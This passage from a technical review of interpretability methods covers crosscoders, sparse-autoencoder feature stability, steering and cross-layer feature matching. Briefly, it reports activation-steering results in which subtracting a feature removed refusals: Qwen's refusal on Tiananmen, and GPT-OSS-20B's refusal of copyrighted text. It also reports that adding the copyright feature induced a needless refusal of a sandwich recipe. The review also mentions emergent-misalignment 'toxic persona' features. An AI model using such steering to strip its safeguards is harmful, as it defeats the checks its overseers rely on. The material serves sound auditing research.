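- Use the map to translate a feature's decoder vector from its own model into the other model's coordinates.
- Steer each model with its version of the vector, at strengths from 0 to 10, while it answers open prompts such as "Tell me something".
- Ask Claude Opus 4.1 to rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

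A score of 1 means the feature has nearly the same effect in both models, and a score of 5 means the effects have nothing in common.

The researchers scored samples of features from a dedicated-feature crosscoder and an ordinary one, keeping only features that were active, easy to describe and clearly effective in their own model. The dedicated features' scores clustered at 5. For the ordinary crosscoder, the researchers used the 500 features with the most extreme relative norms for each model, and many of these scored 1. Some of the gap is expected, because the average relative norms in these two groups of 500 were 0.89 and 0.17, so the features still wrote to both models.

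The method's best results come from two reserved features. Over 30 prompts, strengthening Llama's feature for American exceptionalism made Llama's answers steadily more nationalistic, while the translated vector left Qwen at the lowest rating. Qwen's feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party steered Qwen's answers in both directions and had almost no effect in Llama. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Subtracting the feature led to a more truthful answer, so the direction can override at least one of Qwen's ordinary refusals.

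A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. If a translated direction has the same effect in the other model, both models can evidently respond to it. A high score may mean that the second model has no equivalent, or that the translation failed. For example, a feature for floating islands got a score of 5. At strength 5, Llama described itself as a floating island resort, while Qwen produced repetitive sentences about "the user". Claude, which had been told to ignore incoherence, concluded that the two effects were entirely different. But Qwen may well represent floating islands with another direction that the translated vector missed.

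The formula for the translation could itself cause failures. The map for activations has the form T(x) = Wx + b, where b is a fixed offset. A steering direction d is a difference between two activations, so its translation should be

T(x + d) − T(x) = Wd

The appendix gives the formula for translating a feature direction d as Wd + b. If W left every vector unchanged and b were (0, 5), the direction (1, 0) would become (1, 5), which points in a very different direction. Every translated feature would contain the same unrelated offset. In three of the paper's five worked examples, Qwen's answers drift into repetition about "the user", although the features concern different subjects. A shared offset could cause this, but so could steering Qwen too strongly. The main text describes the map as linear, without an offset, so the formula may not match what the researchers ran.

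A researcher comparing a base model with its fine-tune could avoid this translation by trying the same vector in both checkpoints. If the vector failed to transfer, the result would still be ambiguous, because fine-tuning might have rotated the direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken treat the score as a useful proxy, not definitive evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model.

### Strength, side effects and the judge

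A steering result also depends on the steering strength. OpenAI's SAE uses 64 features per token. If those features were perpendicular and equally strong, each would have 1/√64 = 0.125 times the length of the activation. The first sweep used a strength of 0.4, about three times that value, and the highest permitted strength was 0.75, six times that value. This comparison is rough because real features vary in strength, but it suggests that some of the steering went well beyond what the model normally does.

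OpenAI's rule for choosing the steering strength also affects which features rank as important, because it allows stronger steering for features that do little damage to coherence than for those that quickly make the output incoherent. The researchers steered only at the layer where they had trained the SAE, and steering at another layer might have different effects.

Jiralerspong and Bricken define a strength of 1 as the highest firing strength they observed for a feature in the training data. When they steered Llama with the floating-islands feature, it still gave an ordinary answer at strength 3, and the islands appeared at 5. The steered answer fits the feature's label, but it is weak evidence of how Llama behaves when the feature fires within its natural range.

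Side effects can show that a feature's label is too broad or too narrow, which observing only the strongest intended effect would miss. In a second comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a copyright feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Subtracting it stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, but the model then mostly invented passages instead of reciting the real ones. Adding it made the model cite copyright as a reason not to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The feature seems to control refusal on copyright grounds and to have little to do with recognising or remembering protected works.

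Most of these studies rely on a language model to judge the effects of steering, and that model's instructions can favour one interpretation. OpenAI's grader had a category for obviously satirical or absurd answers, which did not count as misaligned, but it was told to exclude harmful answers from that category even if they seemed to be jokes. Wang and colleagues link six of their ten strongest features to sarcasm, directly or loosely. Such a feature could raise the misalignment score by making GPT-4o joke about crimes, without giving it anything like malicious intent.

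For the exclusivity score, Claude wrote the feature descriptions, judged which features had a clear steering effect, and compared the effects across models. The sample began with 3,000 features, and the researchers checked 25 of Claude's similarity ratings by hand. If Claude tended to misread a certain kind of output, the error could affect several of these steps.

### Random directions and simple averages

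Researchers can check a steering result by repeating it with random directions of the same length. If these have a similar effect, the effect comes from changing the activations at all, not from the feature's meaning. When researchers choose the best few features from a large pool, they should select the random directions in the same way. For OpenAI's experiment, they would steer with 1,000 random directions and keep the ten that caused the most misalignment. Wang and colleagues do not describe such a control, although it helps that their ten features worked across several fine-tuned models.

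*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses random controls more systematically. It studies a subspace, a set of several directions, and extracts it before any misaligned model exists. This avoids the risk of merely describing a model that has already gone wrong. The paper compares each main intervention with a matched random one, and argues that superposition makes a random control with the same number of dimensions necessary.

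Because concepts overlap, removing any subspace weakens all of them a little. A random 50-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space contains, on average, 5% of any vector's squared length. If misalignment falls after someone deletes a persona subspace, part of the fall could come from this general damage.

A feature can pass a random control even if no ordinary decision depends on it, as formal tone would in the invented refusal case. Formal tone does feed into the score, so in a realistic space of thousands of dimensions its direction would affect the score far more than a typical random one. To test whether ordinary decisions depend on a feature, a researcher has to remove the amount of it that is actually present, as in the last row of the table.

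A simple difference between average activations is a harder baseline to beat. Wang and colleagues cite work that subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this difference to an aligned model's activations made it misaligned, and removing it from those of many misaligned models made them more aligned. Finding a direction that acts in both checkpoints therefore doesn't require a sparse dictionary. Wang and colleagues report mixed results from studies comparing SAE features with simpler steering vectors. They found their SAE quicker to work with, and it separated the toxic persona from several kinds of sarcasm, which a single average would combine.

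A steering direction can also be effective without matching any feature in the dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour in Llama, which they had derived without a dictionary, with all 131,072 of their crosscoder's features. The highest cosine similarities were 0.35, 0.38 and 0.26 respectively. Chance would give a maximum of about 0.07 in a space of this size, so the vectors were related to some features but did not closely match any of them.

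They then translated the sycophancy vector for Qwen by averaging the Qwen decoder vectors of the ten most similar shared features. The translated vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. The researchers constructed this vector themselves and did not need to find a sycophancy feature in Qwen.

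## Changed dictionaries and contexts: is there one definite concept to find?

Jiralerspong and Bricken translated their sycophancy vector by averaging ten features. The dictionary may have split sycophancy across those features, and another dictionary might have given it a single one. Researchers usually train one dictionary and read off its exclusive features. If a retrained dictionary divides the same activations differently, a concept can look new in one dictionary but not in the other, even though neither checkpoint has changed.

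*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) sets out three requirements for a definite list of concepts. The list must be unique, with no equally good alternative; complete, with nothing missing; and atomic, with no entry that breaks down into smaller ones. The paper's experiments suggest that SAEs do not produce such a list.

### Splitting and combining

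Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Splitting can change the result of a comparison. Suppose both checkpoints refuse questions about weapons, but only the fine-tuned model refuses questions about medicine. Refusal has the same direction and strength in both, and a sample contains 50 tokens of each kind. A small crosscoder might have one refusal feature that fires at strength 1 on all 100 tokens. Its best base decoder vector is half as long as the fine-tuned one, because the base model refuses on only half the tokens. A larger crosscoder might have two features:

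| Feature | Base length | Fine-tuned length | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dictionary: refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Large dictionary: refusal about weapons | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Large dictionary: refusal about medicine | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The small dictionary contains no new features by Minder and colleagues' cut-offs, and the large dictionary contains one. An even larger dictionary would contain two if it separated questions about drugs from questions about surgery. Each dictionary describes the activations reasonably well, but the number of "added concepts" depends on the dictionary's size.

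Larger dictionaries subdivide the features of smaller ones, but they also capture information that the smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues moved features one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rose, the combined dictionary represented the same thing twice. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

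Adding a feature from the larger of the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries to the smaller one tended to reduce the error if the feature's cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. One such feature fired on "make sure" and had a similarity of only about 0.3 to its nearest counterparts. Adding all the features below the threshold cut the error by almost 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed some concepts altogether. For Gemma, the threshold that separated new information from duplication was about 0.4, so no single similarity value can define "the same feature" for every model.

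Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features uses two of them, "blue" and "square", to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one. Training for sparsity therefore favours a "blue square" feature, even if the model computes colour and shape separately.

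To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained what they call a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE instead of a model's activations. It broke 49,152 decoder vectors into combinations of 2,304 components, with about four per vector. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, Germany, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

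They checked these breakdowns by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's components and asking it to pick the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random features, so a rough idea of the subject would often be enough. The components explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The Einstein feature is therefore partly a combination of more general concepts, but it may also contain something they don't capture.

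A secondary dictionary could help interpret features exclusive to one model. For example, a feature for refusing medical questions might appear only in the fine-tuned model. If it broke down into refusal and medicine, and shared features already represented both, then fine-tuning would have combined two old concepts in a new way.

### Absorption

A general feature can also unexpectedly fail to fire on some inputs it should cover, because a more specific feature fires there instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe such cases in *A is for Absorption* and call the effect feature absorption.

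Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation for "short" is the sum of the two. A dictionary can reconstruct it perfectly in either of these ways:

| Features that fire on "short" | Slots under BatchTopK | L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" and "short" | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One "short" feature that writes both directions | 1 | √2 = 1.41 |

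Both sparsity rules favour the second solution. The "starts with S" feature still fires on "sun" and "salt" but not on "short", so it looks like a reliable detector if the test words don't include "short".

Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. They located the "starts with S" direction using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. The main feature for this direction did not fire on "short", but a feature for that word did. The word feature was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe as the main feature, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on whether the model named the correct first letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the probe direction from the feature, which is good evidence that the feature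 had absorbed the spelling information.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

A crosscoder's loss also rewards absorption. In the invented medical case, it can favour a medical feature that also represents disclaimers in the fine-tuned model. The general disclaimer feature would then fire on legal text but not on medical questions. A researcher who monitored only that feature would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning hadn't changed the model's use of disclaimers. An auditor who relies on a single feature to detect deception or refusal faces the same risk, because the concept can be present even when the feature doesn't fire.

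### Hedging

A dictionary that is too small causes a different error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they show that if two concepts are correlated and only one has a feature, that feature will mix in part of the other. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity. It distorts the features that the dictionary learns, while the competition in the synthetic tests determines which concepts get a feature at all.

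One of their examples uses a general concept that occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with a more specific concept on another 10%. The two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the dictionary has room for one feature, which uses the same direction for reading and writing. The calculation gives:

| Direction of the feature | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), the general concept alone | 0.100 |
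| (0.96, 0.29), the best mixture | 0.070 |

The mixture therefore has a lower training loss, even though the specific concept is absent from three quarters of the tokens on which the feature fires. Adding a sparsity penalty did not change the best direction in this example.

If the general concept is medicine and the specific one is a disclaimer, the mixed feature fires at 0.96 on medical text without a disclaimer and at 1.25 on medical text with one. Its strongest firings would all be on passages with disclaimers. Someone who read those passages would probably label the feature "medical disclaimers", which is wrong for most of the text it fires on.

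To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old features had been carrying parts of the newly represented concepts, their decoder vectors should lose those parts. The researchers measured how far the old vectors moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. When they added a single feature that seemed to track style sheets in web pages, the old feature that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such sheets.

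Hedging fell sharply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 features, but never reached zero. It seemed worse under BatchTopK than under an L1 penalty. BatchTopK avoids the L1 artefacts that make shared concepts look specific to one model, but its individual features may be less pure.

In a comparison of two checkpoints, hedging can affect the two decoder vectors differently. Suppose only the fine-tuned model adds disclaimers when answering some medical questions, and the crosscoder has no room for a separate disclaimer feature. The medical feature's decoder vector for the fine-tuned model will then shift towards the disclaimer direction, while its vector for the base model will not, so their cosine similarity falls below 1. This correctly indicates a change, but a researcher could mistake it for a rotation of the concept of medicine itself.

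Enlarging the dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption more common. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors in an SAE with nested parts, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself. In a small artificial example, the right weighting of the parts gave almost perfect features. In Gemma, weighting the parts this way improved several test scores, but they don't expect one weighting to suit every concept.

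### The same data with different random seeds

Dictionaries can also differ when their size and training data are the same, because training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its results were robust across two seeds. Later studies with larger dictionaries and other sparsity rules found much less agreement between seeds.

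Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

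Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs and checked how often each feature from one run had a counterpart in the other 95. They compared only decoder vectors, again with a threshold of 0.7. Several of these studies used TopK, which keeps the k strongest firings on each token instead of across a batch.

| Dictionaries | Features | Average share matched in another run |
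|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues, GPT-2 Small, L1 | pairs of equal size | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2, TopK | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M, TopK | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The rows differ in model, layer and matching test as well as size, so they don't isolate a single cause. In separate tests, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added features or let more features fire per token. Overlap rose with longer training and was higher with an L1 penalty than with TopK.

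Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed the effect of the sparsity rule. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. With about 60 features active per token, 81% of features were stable under L1, compared with 52% under TopK or BatchTopK. However, the L1 dictionary explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%.

This makes it hard to choose a crosscoder for model diffing, because L1 crosscoders also produce the most false exclusive features. A feature that reappears under every seed can still be false. If the loss rewards deleting a weak base vector, it does so in every run, so the same false "new concept" will keep appearing. Testing several seeds therefore can't replace Latent Scaling.

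A feature that appears in only one dictionary can still be meaningful. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of features occurred in only one of them. Some of these features had clear descriptions that predicted well when the features fired, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary therefore misses understandable features that another run would find.

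In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about 10% of features almost never reappeared. These unstable features tended to fire rarely, often on fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable features, even when four times as many were removed to allow for their lower firing rate. Training the SAE on ten times as much text reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

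However, the unstable features together covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty concepts could point in any direction, while another twenty all lay in one plane. Features for the eighty reappeared almost every time, but features for the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because they covered the same plane with different directions in each run. If this happens when comparing two checkpoints, a researcher might correctly conclude that fine-tuning changed a region of activation space, even though the individual "new concepts" found there differ between runs.

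### Random and untrained baselines

A readable label is weak evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. Their features could still get high automated interpretability scores, but very few reappeared across seeds. In this test, reproducibility distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, but interpretability scores did not reliably do so.

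Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the dictionary random instead. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let each decoder vector move only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction. Their main results, mostly for Gemma 2 2B, were:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
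|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores are weaker evidence against trained SAEs than they first appear, because the restricted decoder, which did best overall, was far from random. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction that training finds useful. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the decoders were completely frozen, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. The experiment shows that common tests are too lenient to establish that a dictionary has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism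 of those tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

Their synthetic test is more troubling for comparisons of checkpoints. They built activations from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the same number of features. When all the concepts were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three concepts, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some concepts were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK and two other designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. An SAE is therefore especially likely to miss a concept that fine-tuning adds for rare situations.

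### Repeating the comparison on the same pair

To control for the effects of seed and size, researchers should train several dictionaries on the same two checkpoints, with different seeds and at least two sizes, and look for each exclusive feature in the other dictionaries. A match is useful only if the fine-tuned decoder vector and the relative decoder norm are both similar, because the same direction could count as exclusive in one dictionary and shared in another.

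| Found in the other dictionaries | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A similar exclusive feature | The result does not depend on one run, though the loss could still cause it |
| A similar shared feature | The dictionaries assign the concept to the models differently |
| Several features that together cover the direction | One dictionary has split or combined concepts |
| Nothing similar | The other runs missed a real change, or the feature fits noise |

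A second part of the control is to train the same kind of dictionary on two identical models, where any feature exclusive to one model must be an artefact. This is a serious test for an L1 crosscoder, which is prone to Latent Decoupling, but it is uninformative for a difference SAE, which would have only zero vectors to learn from.

Researchers have run parts of this control on crosscoders. Kassem and colleagues trained Delta-Crosscoder on two copies of Llama and found only shared features. Minder and colleagues compared error rates between two L1 crosscoders for the same pair of Gemma models, but error rates do not show whether particular features reappeared. Jiralerspong and Bricken used five seeds, but on artificial activations. The large studies of random seeds each trained dictionaries on one model at a time, and Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders. We therefore can't infer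 from their percentages how many of the 134 chat-only features in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder would survive retraining.

### Other text, weaker firings and the choice of label

Exclusive features also depend on the text used to find them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found fewer exclusive features when they removed chat transcripts, and Szablewski and colleagues' submarine quirk appeared reliably only on military prompts. A dictionary trained on web pages or code may therefore lack a feature found on chat logs because the concept is rare in that text, even if both checkpoints have the concept. Korznikov and colleagues also cite studies in which SAE features generalised poorly to new tasks.

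The label can fail on new text even if the feature is consistent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues warn that a feature's strongest examples may mislead, and the mixed medical feature above shows one way this can happen. Strong examples also don't show where the feature should have fired but didn't. In the first-letter tests, very sparse SAEs had features that seldom fired on the wrong letter but missed many correct words. Less sparse SAEs tended to make the opposite error, and no SAE matched the linear probe.

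Korznikov and colleagues wrote each feature's label from up to 15 of the passages on which it fired most strongly, then tested the label on 50 passages where the feature fired at varying strengths and 50 where it did not fire. This catches labels that fit only the strongest firings. But the non-firing passages were random, which makes the test easier than Minder and colleagues' version, which used similar passages.

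If a feature fires on apparently different things, there are at least three possible explanations. It may represent one broad concept, it may be polysemantic, or its label may be wrong. For example, suppose a feature fires strongly on requests for medical advice and weakly on questions about tax. Each explanation predicts something different for new prompts:

| Explanation | "Is this wall safe to remove?" | "Who discovered penicillin?" | "What should I cook tonight?" |
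|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concept: questions for a professional | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Polysemantic: medicine and, separately, tax | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Poor label: requests for personal advice | Fires | Silent | Fires |

One prompt of each kind would not show whether the feature is polysemantic or represents one broad concept, since a polysemantic feature could have a third meaning that happens to cover walls. Researchers would need many prompts and a description written before the test. Training a larger dictionary would not answer the question either, because a broad concept could split into medicine and tax just as a polysemantic feature might.

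Labeling a feature by the passages it fires on may also be a mistake. The earlier difference-SAE feature fired on passages about both medicine and tax, but it had a single meaning, the disclaimer it added. Steering can help reveal such a meaning, because adding the feature's direction should produce disclaimers on other subjects too.

### Useful without being unique

Leask and colleagues accept that SAEs can be useful even if they do not find canonical units, and suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In their tests, the best size for predicting a concept from a single feature varied between datasets. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe a dictionary as a pragmatically useful way to divide up activations.

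This is a good defence of using dictionaries to generate hypotheses. The steering results for OpenAI's toxic persona feature would still hold even if another SAE split the persona into three features. The same applies to a feature that detects a known behaviour, if researchers test it on new examples and measure how many cases it misses.

The defence gives less support to claims about the whole dictionary. Feature splitting alone can change the number of exclusive features, so that number does not measure how many concepts fine-tuning added. Another dictionary size or seed might reveal a concept that seems to be missing, so a missing feature is not evidence that a model lacks the concept. An auditor also can't treat a reviewed list of features as a complete list of changes.

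If usefulness is the standard, dictionaries also have to do better than simpler methods. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues cite studies in which SAEs did worse than other methods at steering and at detecting concepts, including simple probes trained on very few examples. But probes need labelled examples, so they are little help to an auditor who does not yet know what to look for.

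## Comparisons across layers: why a feature may not carry over

Retraining a dictionary at the same layer can change which features it contains. At another layer the activations change too, so a feature that works at layer 13 may fail at layer 18 even if both dictionaries are perfect. The main comparisons of two checkpoints each used one middle layer, such as layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Without some evidence on how features change between layers, we can infer little about the rest of the model from these results.

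### Four ways to fail

Suppose a researcher takes a feature from one layer and applies its direction and firing threshold unchanged at a later layer. The feature can fail there for four reasons:

- The concept is absent from the later layer, at least at that token.
- The concept is present, but along a different direction.
- The concept has kept its direction, but its strength has changed relative to the threshold, so the feature fires too often or too rarely.
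- The feature still detects the concept, but adding its direction no longer has the same effect on the output.

A concept whose direction changes between layers can seem to have disappeared, just as it can between checkpoints. In a two-dimensional example, a concept contributes (2, 0) to the activation at layer 10, and a feature fires when the activation's component along (1, 0) exceeds 1.2. By layer 14 the concept's direction has turned by 60 degrees, so it contributes (1, 1.73), which still has length 2. The component along (1, 0) is now 2 × cos 60° = 1, so the feature does not fire even though the concept is still present at the same strength. A feature with the direction (0.5, 0.87) would measure 2 and fire.

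The loss is larger for reconstruction. The old direction can recover at most (1, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 1.73). The squared error is 3 out of a possible 4, so the old direction accounts for half the vector's length but only a quarter of its squared length.

The direction that represents a concept can easily change between layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream vector it receives. If a concept contributes (1, 0) and a later multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds (0, 1.73) whenever the concept is present, the sum points 60 degrees away from the original direction. The original component is still there, but later layers may mostly use the new one.

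A feature's threshold can fail at another layer even if the concept's direction stays the same. Suppose text containing the concept measures 2 along that direction at layer 10 and unrelated text never exceeds 0.8, so a threshold of 1.2 separates them. If every activation is twice as long at layer 14, the concept measures 4 and unrelated text measures up to 1.6, so the feature also fires on some unrelated text.

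Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, found that the average threshold in published SAEs for Gemma 2 rises with the length of the activations. They correct for this by dividing each feature's encoder weights and bias by its threshold and multiplying its decoder vector by the same number. For example, a feature with a threshold of 2.4 and a decoder vector of length 1 becomes one with a threshold of 1 and a decoder vector of length 2.4. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the decoder lengths reflect the scale of each layer, which improved the matching of features between layers.

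### One crosscoder for 18 layers

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at all 18 layers of a model to follow features through the whole model. It works like the version for two checkpoints, except that each feature has one decoder vector per layer. They first rescaled each layer's activations so that the general growth of activations across layers would not by itself make the decoder vectors longer at later layers.

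In a random sample of 50 features, most had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones before and after it. For some features the length dropped abruptly away from that layer, but for many it declined gradually and stayed substantial across most or all of the model. A gradual increase in length from layer to layer could mean that several layers jointly compute the concept, or that one layer computes it and the next amplifies it. Lindsey and colleagues say that the decoder lengths can't distinguish these two cases.

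The directions of the decoder vectors were less stable across layers than their lengths. Some features kept much the same direction wherever their decoder vectors were long. Others changed direction as their vectors got shorter, and some persisted through the whole model while changing direction rapidly. Overall, directions were much more stable than chance would produce, but they drifted substantially even between layers where the vectors stayed long, so a feature can be strong at two layers and still need a different direction at each.

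Another crosscoder, which compared the residual stream just before an MLP with the vector that the MLP adds to it, helped explain the drift. Many features had decoder vectors of similar length in both places, but the directions of the two vectors were only weakly correlated on average, with wide variation. Lindsey and colleagues infer that MLPs relay many features without transforming them, but write them along a new axis. Adding a vector along a new axis is also what rotated the concept's direction in the two-dimensional example.

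The same crosscoder had features that appeared only in the MLP's output. One of these, for words indicating uniqueness, combined inputs for particular words like "special". Because the crosscoder used the L1 penalty, some of these features may also have been present before the MLP, but more weakly.

Training one crosscoder with 100,000 features for all layers takes as much compute as training 18 separate SAEs with 100,000 features each, or 1.8 million features in total. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a lower loss, because it doesn't need 18 features for a concept that persists across layers. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

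A crosscoder also can't show which layers contain a concept on a given token, because each feature has a single activation per token, shared by all the layers.

### When a feature fires at each layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) instead trained a single SAE on activations from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. A feature then has the same direction throughout the model but can fire at some layers and not others.

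On a single token, a feature usually fired at just one layer, although it had been expected to switch on at some layer and stay on. The spread across layers for one token was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's overall spread. Over ten million tokens, however, most features fired at several layers, and the spread within individual features made up 54% to 88% of the total variance across layers. For example, a feature might fire at layer 5 on one word and at layer 9 on another, but seldom at both layers on the same word.

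This pattern could arise if a concept's direction changes from layer to layer, because the concept would then need a different feature at each layer. Lawson and colleagues tested this with a tuned lens, a learned map that translates each layer's activations into the coordinates of the last layer. With the lens, features stayed active over more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern was similar. A change of coordinates common to all concepts therefore seems to explain only part of the pattern. The sparsity rule may explain some of the rest. The SAE keeps only 32 features per activation, so a feature can drop out when others become stronger, even if its concept is still present.

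Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, looked for absent concepts more directly. They used existing SAEs for GPT-2 Small and correlated feature firings in adjacent layers. One feature for panic had a close counterpart at each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. But at a cut-off of 0.95, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. This cut-off is strict, since a feature with a correlation of 0.9 to its nearest counterpart counts as having disappeared.

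A feature could also seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE failed to learn it. To test this, Balcells and colleagues checked whether the missing features' directions were present in the part of the next layer's activation that its SAE did not reconstruct. They found no evidence that they were, and suggest that the features had split or merged with others. However, they checked only the old directions, so they could have missed concepts whose directions had changed between layers.

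### How often features match

Other researchers match features by their decoder vectors, which requires no text. Balagansky and colleagues paired every feature in one layer's SAE with exactly one feature in another's, choosing pairs to minimise the squared distance between the SAEs' weights. A language model then compared the descriptions of the paired features. When the matching started from layers 10, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2, similarity declined gradually but remained considerable for about five layers.

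Before layer 10, almost no matched feature pairs had the same meaning. This may be partly because the dictionaries differ in how many features are active at once. The SAEs for layers 2, 3 and 4 average 141, 59 and 125 active features per token, so one-to-one matching can't fit them well. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar numbers of active features, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations better.

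Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, match features by the contexts in which they fire. For each feature, they take the tokens where it fires most strongly and look up the target layer's activations at those tokens. The distance between two features is how far one set of activations would have to move to coincide with the other, with stronger firings counting for more. All the activations come from the same layer, so a change in a feature's direction between layers doesn't affect the comparison.

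They sampled 100 pairs for each combination of layers and had a language model judge whether the two features had similar meanings:

| Layers matched | By firing contexts | By cosine similarity of decoder vectors | By squared distance of decoder vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
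| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% |

In Gemma, comparing features by context gave almost three times as many matches between adjacent layers as comparing them by direction, which suggests that many concepts occur at both layers but along different directions. The Gemma SAEs describe only what each MLP adds, while the GPT-2 SAEs describe the residual stream, which also carries forward vectors from earlier layers. The contrast between the models therefore fits the finding that MLPs write concepts from earlier layers along new directions, though the models and SAEs also differ in other ways.

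The judge may favour matching by context, because the descriptions it compared were also based on the tokens on which the features fire. When Cao and colleagues replaced features with their matches at layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, the model's prediction loss was 2.748 with all three methods. The matches found by context seem to have more similar meanings, but they worked no better as replacements in this test.

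*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) traces where features come from by using cosine similarity to compare each feature in a layer's output with the closest features in the layer's input, attention output and MLP output. One particle-physics feature at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B had a similarity of 0.48 (an angle of about 61 degrees) to the closest feature in the previous layer, and 0.79 to the closest MLP feature. The particle-physics feature's meaning also moved towards theories of gauge bosons, the particles that carry forces. Unlike the concept in the invented example, this one apparently changed direction because the MLP added something new to it.

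One study tested whether such links are causal by removing the closest earlier feature and recording whether the later one stopped firing. This switched the later feature off much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. In most cases, though, switching it off required removing all the matched features from the input, attention and MLP, so no single match accounted for it.

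### Steering at other layers

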